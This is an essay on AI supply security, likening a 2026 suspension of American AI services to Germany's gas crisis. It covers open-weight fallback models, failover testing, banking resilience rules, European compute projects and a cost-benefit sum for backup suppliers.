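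The comparison is probably biased towards the local system. Llama 3.3 70B scored the answers, and the researchers' own model derives from it, so it may give higher scores to familiar wording. The local system also wrongly rejected 6% of legitimate questions as off-topic. Even so, a ministry could use it as a fallback, and perhaps as the main service.

The local system was cheap but slow. It ran on ten mid-range chips that cost around €100,000 in total. With 100 people using it at once, nearly all of them got 100 tokens, or about 75 words, within half a minute. With 500 users, the slowest waited about a minute and a half. A much smaller model on the same machines answered 500 users within 15 seconds, but it scored only 2.84 on the plain questions.

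Programming and cyber-defence are harder to protect against a cut-off. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, at ten times the cost. The article also reports that K3.1 Pro, a newer Kimi model, beat Ergo on two other coding tests. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3's hacking skills in July, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise their results.

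| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Portuguese public services, score out of 5 | 4.14 (Gervásio 70B) | 4.02 (commercial chatbot) |
| Amazon's coding test, tasks passed | 65% (Ergo) | 85% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Complete break-ins to a simulated company network | 1 in 10 (Kimi K3) | 6 or 7 in 10 (strongest models) |
| Taking full control through 41 known flaws in browser software | 0 (Kimi K3) | About 20 (strongest models) |

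The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap on the last two rows. The gap still matters for the security teams that lost Mythos 5 in June, because their attackers might be using something better than the fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski, who call the trailing capability "a floor, not parity", argue that much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to repair first, does not need the best model.

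By one cited estimate, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The same 64 chips could therefore run a considerably better fallback model in two years, as long as someone keeps publishing the weights.

### Rehearsal

A fallback that nobody has tried exists mostly on paper, and Europe had many such fallbacks for gas. The European Court of Auditors found that in the 2019 planning round, 18 member states never finished revising their prevention and emergency plans. Neighbouring countries also had to agree how to share gas in an emergency, which the European Commission thought would take 40 agreements by December 2018. Governments had signed none by then and only eight by January 2024. Six countries' plans included cutting off gas to a neighbour.

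Physical preparations worked better. After the earlier crises, the EU had made most cross-border pipelines able to carry gas in both directions, and in 2022 gas flowed from west to east instead of east to west. In 2018 German federal and state authorities also rehearsed a gas shortage in southern Germany, and the Federal Network Agency practised deciding which customers to disconnect. As Volk explains, the agency had already asked large users how much gas they could do without.

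The AI equivalent of a two-way pipeline is software that can send its requests to more than one model. The customer keeps its instructions, test cases and past results in its own files and adjusts the instructions for each model in advance. Staff then test failover, the prepared switch to a backup model, in three steps. First, they run last month's cases through the backup and compare the answers. Next, they switch live work to it for an hour or two, without choosing a quiet time. Finally, they test switching back, because new records may have built up in the backup system.

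The Portuguese trial shows why the middle step matters. The local system first ran one copy of the model across all ten chips. It served 100 people without trouble, but with 500 it produced errors or stopped responding. The researchers found this only because they simulated that many users, and they fixed it by running two copies on the same chips and dividing the requests between them.

A company can also send, say, 5% of its ordinary work to the backup model every day, which tests it continuously and teaches staff how it tends to fail. This takes little extra work for a chatbot but more for a hospital, where somebody has to approve the backup for use with patients.

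### Contracts, and the rules for banks

The gas contracts bound Gazprom for decades and made it liable if it broke them. In June 2024 an arbitration tribunal awarded Uniper more than €13 billion for the gas Gazprom had failed to deliver. Uniper had little hope of collecting the money, because the Russian state was not going to enforce the award.

An AI customer is in a weaker position, because a provider that cuts off access on its government's orders will normally not have broken the contract. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and public bodies lost access in June without any contractual remedy. They recommend asking for notice and a transition period where a provider will agree to them. Such terms help with the provider's own decisions, such as retiring a model or raising its price, but not with a government order. An export ban would probably also block an arrangement in which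 a third party holds a copy of the model and releases it if the provider fails, because the release would itself be an export.

Financial firms have the most developed rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and similar firms since January 2025, and covers the digital services they buy from others. Before a bank signs a contract for a critical function, it must consider how easily it could replace the provider and whether it already depends on the same company, or closely connected ones, for other critical work. It must have a tested exit plan and a contract that requires the provider to keep serving it while it moves to a replacement. It must also test its continuity plans at least once a year, including a switch to backup systems.

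DORA also lets supervisors see how many banks rely on the same company, which no single bank can see for itself. Banks must keep a register of their contracts, and in November 2025 the European supervisors used these registers to name 19 critical providers, which they now oversee directly. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, though a bank may well use the two companies' models through those clouds.

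The act doesn't cap concentration. Every bank may depend on the same provider, as long as each has weighed that dependence and written down its reasons for keeping it. European supervisors also can't compel a transition period that Washington has forbidden. But no comparable register exists for hospitals or ministries, and creating one would cost little. It would have to record the model behind each product as well as the firm that sold it, since buyers often don't know which model they are using.

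### What Brussels and Berlin are building

The European Commission's technology-sovereignty package of June 2026, which includes the proposed cloud and AI act, mostly aims to increase supply. An earlier programme, InvestAI, plans to raise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, while Woodward and Rogoyski put SpaceXAI's newest site at 550,000 chips. These plans resemble the gas terminals that Germany failed to build before 2022. They widen the choice of suppliers over several years, but neither the act's capacity target nor its procurement rule requires hospitals to keep a fallback.

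Some German projects address where a model runs more than who can withdraw it. In September 2025 the software company SAP and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany", a service for public authorities that an SAP subsidiary would run in German data centres on Microsoft's technology. The service should keep documents in the country, but a licence requirement like the one of 12 June would cover it too.

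Projects that give Germany its own chips are closer to a gas reserve. In November 2025 Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced a €1 billion data centre in Munich with up to 10,000 chips. If it did nothing else, it could run about 150 copies of Kimi K3 at the recommended size. The federal government's IT centre also offers ministries open-weight models on the state's own computers. Merz has promised to quadruple the country's computing capacity by 2030, which would help if part of the new capacity were set aside for emergencies, as the gas operators want to do with 24 TWh of gas.

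Woodward and Rogoyski propose combining several of these measures. They think no state outside the United States and China can train frontier models, and that trying would divert money from better uses. A state can instead negotiate guarantees of access, run models on its own territory, hold open-weight models in reserve, share capacity with its neighbours, train people and keep up ordinary cyber-security. They give rough costs for the parts a country without a frontier laboratory can buy.

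| What the country buys | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Computers at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work |
| Open-weight models adapted to the national language | Under $10 million per model |
| Independent testing, and people who can run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

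For a single organisation, they recommend two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and an open-weight fallback, ideally hosted domestically. The advice about different countries is hard to follow as it stands because, by their own account, the leading producers are American and Chinese, and a German hospital can't send patients' records to a service in China. In practice, the hospital would have to download the Chinese model.

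They also want governments to obtain published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies, as countries do for energy and defence supplies. This will be slow, since Germany's neighbours took years to sign gas-sharing agreements even within the EU. The American government at least accepts the underlying worry. In a memorandum of June 2026, issued a week before the suspension, the president told national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep control over their own systems.

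The most likely objection to all this spending is that June 2026 was an aberration that ended within three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked, and that officials have since acquired a regular process for reviewing new models. Another objection is that software controls leak, as the American restrictions on encryption did in the 1990s. They accept this but point out that the leak may take months or years, which is a long time to be without a defence. Woodward and Rogoyski raise a third objection themselves. Most break-ins still exploit unpatched software and stolen passwords, and the two think a poor country would almost certainly gain more protection from fixing those than from training a model. The same could be said of a hospital with one overworked IT department, for which only the cheaper items in the strategy make sense.

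### Exchanging one dependence for another

Diversifying was the usual advice after 2022, and BDEW (2026), the energy industry's association, still urges Germany to avoid relying too heavily on single suppliers or countries of origin. Germany's gas imports are still concentrated, however. In 2024, according to the Federal Network Agency, 48% came from Norway, 25% from the Netherlands, 18% from Belgium and 8% through Germany's own terminals. Norway's share is not far below the 55% that Russia held in 2020. On Hirschman's index, where a country with one supplier scores 100, Germany has moved only from about 64 to 58.

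The figures also don't show where the gas was produced, because much of what Germany imports from Belgium and the Netherlands arrived there by ship. *Energiekrise und Klimaschutz* (2026), an advocacy paper that argues for giving up gas, estimates that about a third of German gas imports now originate in the United States. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the gas Germany buys from its neighbours contains the same share of American gas as the gas those countries use themselves.

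Germany is still safer than in 2021. A Norwegian pipeline failure would be serious, but ships could bring some of the missing gas, and Norway has no evident reason to stop selling. The danger now is high prices, because sellers who can ship gas to Germany can also ship it elsewhere. The German price rose during the Iran war, and by the end of March it was 64% higher than at the start of winter, though nobody had cut Germany off.

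The obvious alternative to American AI services is Chinese open-weight models. A downloaded model is a better hedge than a shipload of gas because its developer cannot recall it. Beijing could still stop Chinese companies from publishing newer models, which would leave users with one that slowly falls behind. Users also have to trust a model whose training they did not see, and anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights.

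American policy could also restrict the hedge. Woodward and Rogoyski cite July 2026 reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A start-up association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies to oppose the limits, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite. If such limits applied to allies, the US government could restrict both a European ministry's main service and its substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organisations to store lawful copies of the models on their own computers instead of relying on a website or cloud company to supply them when needed.

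Diversifying suppliers is easier for AI than for gas. A terminal for ships cannot receive gas from a pipeline, so each new source of gas needs its own expensive equipment. The same chips, however, can run a Chinese, French or American open-weight model, and storing the files costs almost nothing. A ministry can keep copies of Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo and decide later which one it trusts or may lawfully use. It would still depend on the chips, nearly all of which are American designs made in Taiwan. But chips already delivered keep working for years after an embargo, which gives the ministry time to adapt that a user of a remote service doesn't have.

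### What a spare supplier is worth

Before 2022, governments considered a total Russian gas cut-off very unlikely, and any probability for an AI cut-off would also be a guess. It is easier to calculate how likely a cut-off must be to justify a safeguard. A safeguard that costs C a year and would avoid a loss of A in a cut-off pays for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above C / A.

Suppose a hospital group that loses its AI spends €50,000 a day on overtime and cancelled appointments. An 18-day interruption, as long as the June suspension, would cost €900,000, and a good fallback might avoid 80% of that, or €720,000. The yearly costs in the table are invented but plausible.

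| Safeguard | Yearly cost, € | Loss avoided, € | Pays if a cut-off comes at least once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider, with regular tests | 40,000 | 720,000 | 18 years |
| Own open-weight model on own chips | 400,000 | 720,000 | Less than 2 years |
| The same model, shared by ten groups | 60,000 each | 720,000 | 12 years |
| Own model, where a cut-off would cost €10 million | 400,000 | 8,000,000 | 20 years |

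A second provider is worth having for almost anyone who would miss the first, but it doesn't help if a government stops both. The group's own model is a good investment for work on which patients' lives depend, but a poor one for letters. Sharing the model among the ten groups lowers the cost enough to justify it for much ordinary work too, if they have enough chips to serve all their urgent patients on the same day.

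The same calculation partly explains what happened with gas. It assumes that the cut-off cost 2% of a year's output, or about €70 billion, and that the two planned terminals would have avoided a tenth of that loss and cost €250 million a year. On those figures, the terminals were worth building if Germany expected a cut-off at least once every 28 years. There was one in the 49 years after the first delivery, so a government that judged only by the record could reasonably have decided against them. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the record was no longer the best guide. But the companies that would have built the terminals expected to bear only a small part of the €70 billion loss, so the terminals were still not worth building for them.
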